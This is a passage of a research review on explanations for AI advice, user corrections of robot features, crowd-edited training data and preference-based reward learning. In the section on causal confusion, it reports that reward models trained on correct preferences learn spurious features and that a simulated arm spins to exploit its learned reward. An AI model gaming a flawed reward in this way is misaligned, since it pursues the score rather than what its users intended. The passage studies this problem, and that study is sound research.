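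A more recent experiment suggests that the form of the counterfactual matters. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI system. Each participant saw either no explanation, a list of important features, counterfactuals with single values, or counterfactuals with ranges of values. They later chose, for each house, between their own estimate and the system's. Participants who had seen ranges chose the system's estimate significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation (p < 0.01), but those who had seen single values did not. When the researchers hid three of the ten house features, the groups no longer differed.

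When they could see the system's prediction, people in the range group also estimated prices better than those without explanations. Röber and colleagues interpret this as better understanding, but the participants may just have stayed closer to the prediction, which was often sensible because it was usually more accurate than their own estimate. When they had to predict the system's output themselves, no group did significantly better than the others. The ranges increased reliance without clearly improving knowledge of what the system responds to. The study measured reliance overall, so it can't show whether people followed more wrong predictions.

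Ordinary explanations can make people agree with advice more often without helping them judge when to agree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, but this difference was not significant. The effect on agreement also did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so there was no sign that the explanations helped people tell them apart.

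Such results also depend on the system's accuracy. When the advice is wrong in five cases out of eight, as in Lee and Chew's study, anything that makes people more skeptical tends to improve their decisions, but the same skepticism would make their decisions worse if the system were nearly always right. A household robot that fails only with glass is closer to the nearly always right system, so its owner needs to become more skeptical of how it handles glass without losing trust in it altogether.

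### Answering before seeing the advice

If people tend to accept advice without thinking, making them think first might help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to do this. Some participants had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the advice and an explanation immediately, or had no AI. Everyone looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

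The study analyzed 199 people, each of whom tried two designs. The table gives their results for finding the ingredient, where guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time. It combines the three designs that encouraged thinking.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Encouraged to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
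| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Encouraging people to think reduced over-reliance by 16 points (p = 0.003), but people with no AI still did much better on the questions where the advice was wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, although a gain of 19 points on a quarter of the questions should have raised it by about five, so people probably rejected more good advice too. They also rated the system as more complex. The reduction in over-reliance was clearest among people who enjoy demanding mental work and was not significant for others.

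The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is the best. Answering first is also not enough on its own. Lee and Chew had people answer first in both conditions, and wrong scores still made laypeople's final judgments worse.

### Correcting a likely mistake

An explanation could also address the mistake a person is likely to make. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* with 628 people who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. The researchers trained a model on earlier participants' choices to predict what most people would pick, and the explanation compared that choice with the AI's. For a retired woman who wanted stronger muscles and more flexibility, for example, the explanation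 said that many people would choose resistance training but that pilates would do more for her flexibility.

Participants practiced on 14 cases, then answered five new ones without help. Guessing would be right 14 percent of the time. Those who had seen these explanations were right 47 percent of the time, after adjusting for how well they had done at the start. The figure was 39 percent for people who had seen ordinary explanations of the AI's choice (p = 0.02) and 32 percent for people who had practiced without AI. People's sense of their own competence did not correlate with how much they had learned.

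The explanations did not reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong during practice, people followed it 58 percent of the time with either kind of explanation. A third group, which answered first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs, followed wrong advice 59 percent of the time. This differs from the result in *To Trust or to Think*, perhaps because a direct rebuttal of someone's answer is more persuasive than a general explanation. The study's design also made over-reliance hard to avoid, because whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative in the predicted comparison was wrong too.

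For a robot, such an explanation might be, "You may think it slows down because glass is fragile, but it also slows down for a shiny steel pan." This would address people's habit of attributing human reasons to robots. But the experiment taught people about exercise, not about what the AI responded to, so it did not test whether such explanations help people understand agents. Someone would also have to know the true cause before writing the explanation.

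People reject wrong advice when they can easily see the error. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), people solved mazes with an AI's help. They relied less on its wrong answers when the explanation highlighted where the AI's route crossed a wall. But a robot's owner often can't see the error as easily, because a run in which the robot responds to the wrong feature may look sensible.

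Warnings may work better if they appear only when people need them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested showing users reasons the AI might be wrong, but only when their trust was high. This reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 percent. Always showing the reasons helped less, and in one task it made decisions worse when trust was high. To time warnings this way, an interface has to keep estimating the user's trust, and a warning based on trust alone can't identify which feature the user has misunderstood.

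### Can confidence be used to filter answers?

Stated confidence alone is a poor way to filter out wrong answers. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers. Keeping only those answers would have raised accuracy from 34.9 to 38.0 percent but discarded 46 percent of the data. Keeping only the 182 "very confident" answers would have raised accuracy slightly less, to 36.8 percent.

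The filter fails because wrong answers were almost as likely to pass it. If a is the share of answers that are right, and r and w are the shares of right and wrong answers that people feel confident about, the accuracy of the answers that remain is

ar / (ar + (1 − a)w).

Here r was 58 percent and w was 51 percent, a ratio of 1.14. For the filter to raise accuracy from 35 to 80 percent, the ratio would have to be more than seven. Even with the video, where confidence rose with accuracy, the ratio was only 1.16, and the filter would have raised accuracy from 53 to 57 percent. Switching from any of the other explanations to the video would have raised accuracy far more than filtering.

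Filtering out unreliable people is not much easier than filtering out unreliable answers. A person's average confidence was very weakly related to their accuracy. The total time they took was a somewhat better guide, with a correlation of 0.33, so excluding people who rush might help. Individual scores ranged from one to nine correct answers out of 16, but luck alone would produce about that much variation among 100 equally skilled people. Researchers who want to identify reliable judges would therefore need many more test questions with known answers.

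Confidence may be more informative with counterfactuals than with these four explanations, especially if people have to make predictions before they rate their confidence. Researchers can check this by including scenes where they know which feature drives the agent and comparing r with w. They would have to repeat the check for each kind of explanation. They would also have to include spurious features among the known causes, because people could be well calibrated about the features a task needs and still be confidently wrong about spurious ones.

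## Can users correct a robot by saying which features should not matter?

The owner of a robot that drops glass mugs might want to tell it that a mug's material should not matter. In 2023, Peng and colleagues built and tested a system that accepts this kind of correction. Counterfactual demonstrations helped users name the feature behind a failure, and users usually recognized when a feature ought to matter. But the study did not train any policy on their answers. Later studies did train on what people said or showed, with mixed results. In the most recent ones, the robot, rather than the user, named the feature.

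### From a failed run to new training data

In the simplest of the study's three environments, an agent has to cross a square to reach a colored goal. It learns from ten 20-step demonstrations. Suppose the goal was red in all of them, but the user's goal is yellow. The agent has never seen a yellow goal and heads the wrong way.

The user marks the run as a failure and demonstrates the right behavior once, by moving the agent to the yellow goal. A program then edits the opening scene, lets the policy run from each edited version, and compares its actions with the user's. With a green or blue goal the agent still gets lost, but with a red one it moves almost exactly as the user did. The program looks for the edit that achieves this with the fewest changes. If s is the original scene, s′ the edited scene and φᵢ the value of feature i, it minimizes

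Σᵢ 1[φᵢ(s′) ≠ φᵢ(s)]

subject to |a′ₜ − aʰₜ| < ε at every step t.

The sum counts the features that changed. The condition requires the policy's action in the edited scene, a′ₜ, to stay within a small distance ε of the user's action, aʰₜ, throughout the run. This is stricter than the definition of a counterfactual state, which only requires a different action.

The user now watches the failed run with the yellow goal beside the successful run with the red one, then says which feature caused the failure and whether it should matter. If the task was "go to any goal", color should not matter. The program then uses data augmentation: it copies the user's demonstration with the goal in each of the four available colors, keeps the 20 moves the same, and trains the policy further on the copies. If the task was "go to the yellow goal", color should matter, so the program uses only the original demonstration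 because the copies might teach the agent that going to a red object is also correct.

The copies save the user a lot of work. In VIMA, the simulated tabletop with 81 colors and 29 shapes, one demonstration can become 81 if an object's color is irrelevant, and 2,349 if its shape is irrelevant too.

However, the copies are correct only if the same movements work for every value of the feature. A user who says a mug's shape should not matter probably means the robot should fetch mugs of any shape, not that it should grip them all in the same place. Peng and colleagues avoid this problem in their mug example by assuming that the glass mug is about the same size and shape as the ceramic ones. A system for real kitchens would need to ask users about the movement as well as the goal.

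The program also needs a list of features that includes the cause, and an editor that can change each feature realistically. A simulator provides both. The search tried every possible value and used inside information about the order of the objects, which the researchers acknowledge may not be practical elsewhere.

### Listing too much or too little

Before the main study, five people tried to select the relevant features in VIMA without counterfactuals. Each did five tasks, and none performed better than chance. The paper doesn't give the chance level. If people chose from four features, the shape and color of the object and of its destination, there were 16 possible combinations, so a random guess would be right about 6 percent of the time. Two correct answers out of five would have been significantly better than that, so probably nobody got more than one right.

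Two of the five listed too many features. When the task was to put a flower on a pan, they included the colors of both, although only the shapes mattered. They said they didn't know how the features would affect the robot, so they included everything to be safe.

The other three listed too few features. When the task was to put an object on a blue pan, they selected the destination's color but not its shape. The destination was a pan in the scene they saw, and they didn't consider that it could be something else. They presumably would have objected if the robot had put the object on a blue bowl.

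These mistakes are about what the task requires rather than what the robot responds to. The paper presents the pilot as a test of whether people can find the cause of a failure, but it counted answers as correct if they contained the true task-relevant features. The pilot therefore shows that people have trouble listing what they want, even before they have to understand a policy. Counterfactuals could help with this too, because seeing a scene with a blue bowl reminds the user that destinations vary.

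### Did the counterfactual demonstrations help?

The main study collected 240 responses from 20 participants, two of whom had worked with machine learning. Each participant did 12 tasks: three in the square, three in a small maze with a key and a locked door, and six in VIMA. In a third of the tasks, an object had a new color or shape. In another third, there was an extra object. In the rest, something else had changed, such as the location of the goal, and the correct answer was "none of the listed features".

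Participants were significantly better at identifying the cause of a failure when they saw a counterfactual demonstration along with the failed run than when they saw the failed run alone (p < 0.001 in all three environments). The benefit was largest in VIMA, which has by far the most possible causes. To reach this significance level in one of the smaller environments, the gap would have to be at least 33 percentage points if ten people took part in each condition, or at least 17 points if all 20 took part in both.

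The researchers don't make clear which of these designs they used. They call the experiment "between-subject", which means that different people took part in each condition. But they also write that participants first answered after seeing the failure, and that "next" they saw a counterfactual and repeated the process. The results give some reason to think that the same people answered twice. Participants judged a feature correctly in 79 percent of the tasks where it mattered. If all 20 people saw counterfactuals, there would have been 80 such tasks, and 63 correct answers would round to 79 percent. With ten people there would have been about 40 tasks, and no whole number out of 40 rounds to 79 percent.

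If the same people did answer twice, some of the gain could come from seeing the problem twice. A control group that rewatched the failed run before answering again would have shown how much. The significance test also treated all answers as independent, although each person gave several.

Listing too much was one of the two mistakes in the pilot, and the scoring was lenient toward it. An answer counted as correct if it included the right object and feature, apparently even if it included others. Someone who selected everything would have been right in eight of the 12 tasks. In the other four, the correct answer was "none" and the program found no valid counterfactual, so participants could have inferred the answer from its absence.

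Even when participants saw a counterfactual, the program had already found the feature, and they only had to notice what differed between the two runs. Peng and colleagues propose that the program also show users the features it edited, so that they can check its conclusion. Users of such a system wouldn't need to find the cause themselves. They would mainly be needed to say whether the feature should matter, which no search of the policy's behavior can reveal.

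The 79 percent is therefore the more important result. Guessing would be right half the time, so people took the task into account, and their answers differed significantly depending on whether the feature mattered (p < 0.001). But the experimenters had told them what the robot was supposed to do. If the instruction is "go to the blue object", it is easy to see that color matters, and people still got about one in five such cases wrong. The paper doesn't report how often they correctly identified an irrelevant feature as irrelevant, although this is the answer that triggers data augmentation.

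### Simulated users and perfect demonstrations

Retraining worked better when the feature was chosen more accurately. The researchers compared four ways of choosing which feature to vary in the new training data: at random, with the accuracy of people who had seen only the failure, with the accuracy of people who had seen counterfactuals, and with perfect accuracy. They then tested each retrained policy on ten new versions of the task. Policies retrained with the accuracy people reached using counterfactuals did better than those retrained with the accuracy people reached without them.

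The training used people's overall accuracy rather than any individual's answers. If people had been right 70 percent of the time, for example, the program would have varied the correct feature 70 percent of the time and a random one otherwise. The pilot shows that real mistakes are less random. People who share a misconception may all name the same wrong feature. The next section covers the consequences of such systematic errors.

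The comparison also never simulated the more dangerous mistake, in which a user wrongly tells the robot to ignore something important, because it covered only tasks in which the changed feature was irrelevant. Judging by the 79 percent figure, users would make this mistake fairly often.

An oracle, a program that already knew the solution, demonstrated the right behavior instead of the participants. This matters because the search requires the policy to match the demonstration at every step. A person might take a slight detour that the policy would never take in any scene, and the search would then find nothing. A larger ε would allow for detours but might also accept edits under which the robot still fails. The study therefore doesn't show whether the method would find the right feature from a lay user's demonstration.

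### Could a language model name the features?

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the 2023 experiment. Instead, several of the same researchers have tried other ways to find out which features matter, often using a language model for part of the task.

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) also used VIMA, with 18 participants from the MIT community. Participants listed the relevant features for tasks such as picking up "something to drink water out of", writing the lists from scratch in one condition and editing GPT-4's drafts in the other. The researchers then trained policies that were given only the listed objects, so this time people's real answers shaped the training. These policies succeeded more often than policies given the whole scene. GPT-4's unedited lists worked about as well as the ones people wrote, and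 took significantly less of the user's time (p < 0.001).

This seems to contradict the pilot, in which people's lists were almost always wrong, but the later study measured how well the policies worked, not whether the lists were exactly right. A list with one unnecessary color may do little harm. The tasks also relied on common sense, such as knowing that a bowl holds water. GPT-4 can supply that kind of knowledge, but not the fact that a particular owner regards glass mugs as cups.

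One way around this is to question the person when the model's inference about their preferences is uncertain. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) did this with a language model that inferred a person's hidden preferences from changes in their behavior.

In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), the language model GPT-4o compared a human demonstration with the run that scored highest under the robot's current reward function, and named one feature that explained the difference. The program added this feature to the reward function, retrained it, and repeated the comparison until the robot's run was close enough to the demonstration. Because both runs took place in the same scene, the contrast showed what the human wanted but not what the robot was responding to.

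The researchers tested this on a simulated arm carrying coffee, which had to respect one of four preferences, such as keeping away from a laptop. The robot scored between 0.66 and 0.90 when the destination changed, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible run and 1 is the best. It scored between 0.51 and 0.58 when GPT-4o had to list all the features from a description of the task, without a contrast. GPT-4o tended to list many irrelevant features, like the two pilot participants who included everything. No users answered questions in these tests, and the program used the true features to decide when to stop. Models newer than GPT-4o may need the contrast less.

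### Training on what people actually say

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, trained models directly on people's answers, though the task involved mushrooms, not robots. The 36 crowd workers judged 30 pairs of mushrooms that differed in features such as color, smell and weight. One group of 12 only chose the better mushroom. The second group also compared the mushrooms feature by feature, and the third also described in words which features mattered. The third group's answers produced the most accurate model of what made a mushroom good, especially when only a few features counted.

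Much of the benefit came from the features people didn't mention. If someone mentions only color, the program assumes that the other five features were irrelevant to that choice. It swaps those features between the two mushrooms in every combination, which creates up to 31 new training examples from one answer. This works if people mention everything that matters. The participants had a formula for tastiness in front of them, so they had little reason to forget anything. With the three pilot users who overlooked the shape of the pan, the same assumption would have produced false training data from each omission.

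Silence is just as ambiguous when people demonstrate a task. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, explain why with a formula for how likely a person is to demonstrate a run τ:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)).

Here φᵢ(τ) is the value of feature i over the run, such as the distance from a laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how carefully they attended to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations. If the mug passes the laptop at a different distance each time, the robot has to ask whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy keeping the mug upright to attend to the distance.

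In the experiment, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. The experimenters told them the four features the robot should take into account, but the robot's earlier training had neglected one of them. In one condition, the robot just asked for more demonstrations. In another, it first showed how it would currently move. In the third, it named the neglected feature. People who had only watched the robot move often misidentified the neglected feature, even though they knew the four candidates.

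The learned reward improved by 0.021, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its movement. But in the naming condition, the program also assumed that people had concentrated on the named feature. Without this assumption, the reward got worse there too, by 0.017. When the program made the assumption in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming the feature may therefore have made the demonstrations only slightly more informative, and a modest benefit would be hard to detect with 12 people.

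Naming a feature also doesn't specify how the robot should treat it. When the robot said it was uncertain about its distance to the laptop, some people showed it how to stay far away, while others showed it how to work safely nearby. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters, which is essentially the question in the 2023 study.

In their next study, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replaced the demonstrations with a simpler task. Twelve people chose between pairs of simulated runs, with ten pairs for each of two neglected features. The robot learned from each answer before it chose the next pair. In half of the conditions, it told participants which feature it was unsure about. In half, it began with no assumptions about that feature instead of the misleading ones from its earlier training. Each change significantly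 improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and combining them helped more. People also found the questions easier to answer when they knew which feature to look at.

This is the best evidence so far that a robot can learn from ordinary people's answers about a feature. It does not show that people can find the feature themselves, because the experimenters gave the robot the correct feature and the robot passed it on to the participants. The participants also knew what the robot was supposed to value, so they never had to decide that.

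Concentrating on one feature also has drawbacks. One participant wasn't sure how much weight to give it compared with the others, and another preferred to balance them all. The program assumed that people ignored everything except the named feature, so anyone who kept balancing would have given it misleading answers. In simulations with one neglected feature, where the simulated people did ignore the rest, performance rose over the first few questions and then declined. The robot learned to stay away from the laptop, but not how large a detour to make.

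## What happens when mistaken judgments become training data?

In an experiment, someone who misjudges a feature gets a lower score. If a program retrains an agent on that answer, the mistake can affect everything the agent does afterwards. The harm depends on which of two errors the user makes and whether other people make the same one.

Suppose the user of the last section's agent, which has only ever gone to red goals, wants it to go only to yellow goals but says that color should not matter. The program copies the user's demonstration in all four colors, and three of the four copies teach the agent to go where the user doesn't want it. With VIMA's 81 colors, 80 copies would be wrong. If instead the user would accept any goal but says that color should matter, the program trains only on the original demonstration. This adds no wrong examples, but the agent may still fail to reach a green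 goal, in which case the user will have to demonstrate again.

If a user calls a relevant feature irrelevant, the agent learns to ignore something it needs. The opposite mistake misses a chance to help the agent generalize, which can also matter. For example, if an owner says that a mug's material should matter, the robot can go on dropping glass mugs.

A program can take the difference into account. Let p be the probability that a feature should matter, H the harm of teaching the agent to ignore it when it should, and W the cost of a wasted chance to generalize. Making the copies is worthwhile only if pH < (1 − p)W, or

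p < W / (H + W).

If the harm is nine times the waste, the program should make copies only when p, the chance that the feature should matter, is below 10 percent. In the 2023 robot study, people were right about 79 percent of the features that should matter. If they were equally accurate about features that should not, and half of all features should matter, then one person's answer that a feature is irrelevant leaves p at 21 percent, which is too high. If a second person independently agrees, p falls to 6.6 percent.

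The program can also make more cautious copies. In their mushroom study, Peng and colleagues varied the features that people didn't mention by swapping only the values that the two mushrooms already had, rather than using every possible value. This assumes only that a feature didn't matter in that comparison, not that it never matters.

### Can a majority vote remove the errors?

If each person is right with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

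p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If each person is right 79 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three people is right 89 percent of the time, and a vote of five is right 93 percent of the time. But people who share a misconception don't make independent errors. Suppose four in five questions are easy and each person gets 94 percent of them right, while the rest are misleading and each person gets only 19 percent right. Average accuracy is still 79 percent, but voting hardly helps.

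| | One person | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 79% | 89% | 93% |
| One in five questions misleads most people | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Everyone makes the same errors | 79% | 79% | 79% |

In the second row, a very large crowd would be right 80 percent of the time, because it would get every easy question right and every misleading one wrong.

To avoid the more harmful error, a program could ignore a feature only if all three people call it irrelevant. If their errors are independent, all three would wrongly dismiss about 1 percent of relevant features, compared with 11 percent for a majority vote. But they would agree on only 49 percent of the irrelevant features, so the program would miss about half its chances to generalize. If one in five questions is misleading, all three would wrongly dismiss about 11 percent of relevant features.

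People's errors about AI systems probably overlap. When Levy and colleagues asked readers which sentence a language model's reasoning depended on, even the answers that at least half the readers chose were right only 40 percent of the time.

Some developers have counted on variety among people to make up for unreliable individuals. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. It quotes Anthropic researchers who, in 2022, did not filter workers by how well they agreed. The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as worthwhile as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

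A large crowd can still have a consistent bias. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 1,819 people made 18,891 choices between explanations of whether a person or an AI had written a text, and they tended to prefer the longer explanation. The researchers then trained a language model on these choices. In a test, 85 people preferred its explanations to an untrained model's in 62.2 percent of 550 comparisons, where chance was 50 percent. But the trained model often pointed to signs of human authorship even when an AI had written the text. Recruiting more participants would have measured the crowd's preferences more precisely but would not have corrected them.

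Learning algorithms can tolerate some mistakes. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta, 2020) analyzes a setting in which a person labels examples and names features that distinguish them, but sometimes gets these wrong. It proves limits on the resulting losses that do not grow with the number of features, even if an adversary chooses the mistakes.

### What happened when crowd workers edited text?

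The most thorough tests of training on people's counterfactuals come from text classification. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to turn positive movie reviews into negative ones and vice versa, without making unnecessary changes. 518 people contributed edits to this task and a second one described below. The workers' choices of which words to change showed what they thought should matter, rather than what they thought a classifier responds to.

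The method works because workers leave words unchanged when they don't affect the verdict. A classifier trained on ordinary reviews learns to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. Workers have no reason to change the genre when they reverse a review's verdict. Each genre word therefore appears in both a positive and a negative version of the same review, so it no longer predicts the label.

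The table shows results for BERT, a language model from 2018, trained on 3,400 reviews. Half of the movie reviews were positive, so guessing on them would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Training data | Original movie reviews | Edited movie reviews | Amazon reviews | Twitter posts | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| Half original, half edited | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

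The edits slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on the original type of review but raised it on everything else. Simpler classifiers often gained more, with one rising from 67 to 83 percent accuracy on Amazon reviews. The edited data did better in 14 of 15 comparisons across five classifiers and the three outside sources.

The workers rarely edited the same words, however. Two people revised each review, and on average both changed only 25.5 percent of the positions that either changed. The overlap was 42 percent for the shortest reviews and 16 percent for the longest. Each person seems to have found only some of the words that mattered. Kaushik and colleagues then kept one of the two versions at random, which discarded the other person's view of what mattered.

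### When the edits are too narrow

The second task was natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Guessing is right about a third of the time. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the 8,300 examples that Kaushik and colleagues had collected for this task, most of them edited. They compared this model with a second RoBERTa trained on 8,300 unedited examples and tested both on sentences from other sources.

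The edited data did better than the 1,700 original examples alone, but adding new examples helped just as much. Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to pay for edits if an edit takes as long to write as a new example. The edited data also had less varied language, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the unedited data.

On one test, the model trained on edited data did worse than the one trained on just the 1,700 originals. The test added "and false is not true" to every second sentence, which leaves the right answer unchanged.

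*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) traces these failures to the narrow range of features that people edit. In one of its examples, a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating pizza. It follows that two children are eating something. A worker can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every worker changes the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, just as "horror" did in the movie reviews. The classifier then learns to ignore the number, even though changing it would also change the label.

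They also prove this for a simple linear model with one group of relevant features and an equally predictive group of spurious ones. Let a be the share of the relevant signal that comes from the features people edit. With the paper's assumptions, the expected squared error is 1/6 without edits, and with edits it is

(1 − a) / (2(1 + a)).

If people edit everything relevant, a is 1 and the error is zero. If they edit too little, the error is larger than with no edits. Joshi and He put the break-even point at a ≈ 0.77, but their stated assumptions appear to give 0.5.

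Their experiments with RoBERTa show the same pattern. Each training set had 1,400 examples, and each edited set contained only one type of edit. The columns show accuracy on examples made with each type of edit.

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Changed numbers or quantities | Added or removed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 74.9% | 75.2% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Inserted words only | 79.3% | 67.8% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
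| Replaced words only | 68.6% | 79.7% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Replaced phrases only | 76.4% | 77.1% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on inserted words raised accuracy on inserted words by four points but lowered accuracy on negation by 14. Training on replaced phrases did less damage, probably because it covers a wider range of changes. When Joshi and He mixed more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples, the classifier did better on text from other sources.

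Collecting more edits did not solve the problem. In natural language inference, edited data helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples, and unedited data did better beyond that. Edits also seem to help stronger models less. They made little difference to BERT's accuracy on text from other sources (60.2 percent compared with 59.7), but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8 to 70.0 percent.

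The workers' habits also strengthened a spurious feature. Adding "not" is an easy way to contradict a sentence, and after editing, contradictions made up an even larger share of the sentences with negation. Accuracy on sentences that contained a negation but were not contradictions fell from 63.3 to 55.7 percent.

The results were better for yes-or-no questions about a passage, where training on replaced words improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested. The harm from narrow edits therefore depends on the task, and perhaps on how much of the relevant information one type of edit covers.

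In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) later tried to make the edits more varied by letting a language model rewrite reviews more freely while keeping them similar to the originals. In some tests, training on these rewrites worked better than training on people's minimal edits. But the rewrites change several things at once, so even where they are better for training, they would be poor explanations for a lay user trying to isolate one feature.

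### Correct preferences can still teach the wrong feature

Developers often train robots and language models on comparisons instead of edits. A person sees two runs, A and B, and says which is better. A reward model, a network that scores behavior in place of the person, learns a score r that makes these choices likely:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The person never says which feature decided the choice, so the reward model can base its scores on anything that tends to accompany the better run. The robot then learns to get high scores from that model.

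*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this with simulated robot arms. A program that knew the true reward made 52,326 comparisons for each task, so all the labels were correct. The last column shows robots trained directly on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
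|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models were right about nearly all new comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time, but the robots often failed. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Speed had been slightly correlated with reward in the training runs, none of which showed an arm spinning that fast. The new comparisons came from similar runs, so they could not reveal the problem, which appeared only when the robot looked for ways to get a high score.

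Other experiments in the study roughly correspond to the two labeling errors. When the reward model was given irrelevant features, as if someone had labeled them relevant, the reaching robot's performance fell almost in proportion to the number of those features. Removing such features did not help the feeding robot. But when the reward model could not observe the food, as if someone had labeled it irrelevant, the feeding robot's success rate fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent. It brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward fed the patient 99 percent of the time without observing the food, so the reward model needed that information to learn what the patient wanted, but the robot did not need it to do the feeding.

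This supports the view that ignoring a relevant feature can be much worse than including an irrelevant one, at least for the feeding robot. The reaching robot shows that irrelevant features can also be very harmful when the reward model can use them.

### Asking which feature decided the choice

A simple remedy is to ask people why they preferred a run. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) tried this in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, using a simulated car and seven features, such as its speed and its distance from other cars. After choosing between two drives, people said which feature was most responsible for their choice. The comparison gives at most one bit of information, and choosing among seven features can add up to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits.

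The program allowed for mistakes by assuming that people name feature f with a probability proportional to

exp(β θ_f |ΔΦ_f|),

where θ_f is how much the person cares about the feature, ΔΦ_f is how much it differs between the two drives, and β is how reliably they answer. If β is zero, the answer is random and the program learns nothing from it. In simulations, feature answers with realistic random errors still helped. The simulations did not include a misconception that led people to name the same wrong feature repeatedly.

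In the user study, ten students answered 20 queries with the feature question and 20 without it. The program learned a separate driving style from each set. The students then compared the two styles in ten new situations and chose the one learned with feature answers 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. They also rated it a better match for what they wanted. The sample was very small, but each student was the best available judge of their own preferences.

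These students had an easier task than the owner of the robot that drops glass mugs, because they chose from a short list and explained their own preferences rather than the car's behavior. The program also selected pairs of drives that differed in few features, which may have made both questions easier. In a pilot, people's comparisons were more consistent when they also named a feature.

Letting people answer "I don't know" also seems useful. In simulations with one set of preferences, it raised the probability the program assigned to nearly correct preferences from 0.6 to 0.8. But that probability fell to 0.23 when the program chose its queries based on predictions of when people would skip a question.

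### Who supplies the reasons in recent work?

Training on reasons has become more common since 2025, but in most of the recent studies described here, the reasons came from programs or language models instead of lay users.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used simulated reasons for preferences. In its tasks, a robot should always handle the larger of two cubes. During training for each task, the larger cube was always the same color, so a reward model could learn color instead of size. A program supplied the correct preference and gave the cube's larger size as the reason.

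Their method turns each run into a list of numbers φ and the reason into another list ψ. It then splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as ψ,

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ,

and a remainder. Training makes the first part account for the preference and gives both runs the same score on the remainder.

Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colors. For a robot picking up a cube, a reward model trained on that task alone, without reasons, was 54 percent accurate, about the same as guessing. With reasons and training on a second task, accuracy was 82 percent. When the reward model had only camera images, accuracy without reasons was 17 percent, far below chance, because the model mostly followed the color. With reasons and four tasks, it was 96 percent. In the version without images, accuracy was still 78 percent when only a quarter of the preferences came with reasons.

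As in the mushroom study, this works only if people mention everything that mattered. The researchers therefore tried a looser rule as well, under which the stated reason only has to explain more of the preference than everything else does. The looser rule did better when several reasons were possible and the background color was misleading. Its accuracy was 79 percent on one task and 90 percent on another, compared with 71 and 76 percent under the strict rule. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from real people may be noisy or costly to collect.

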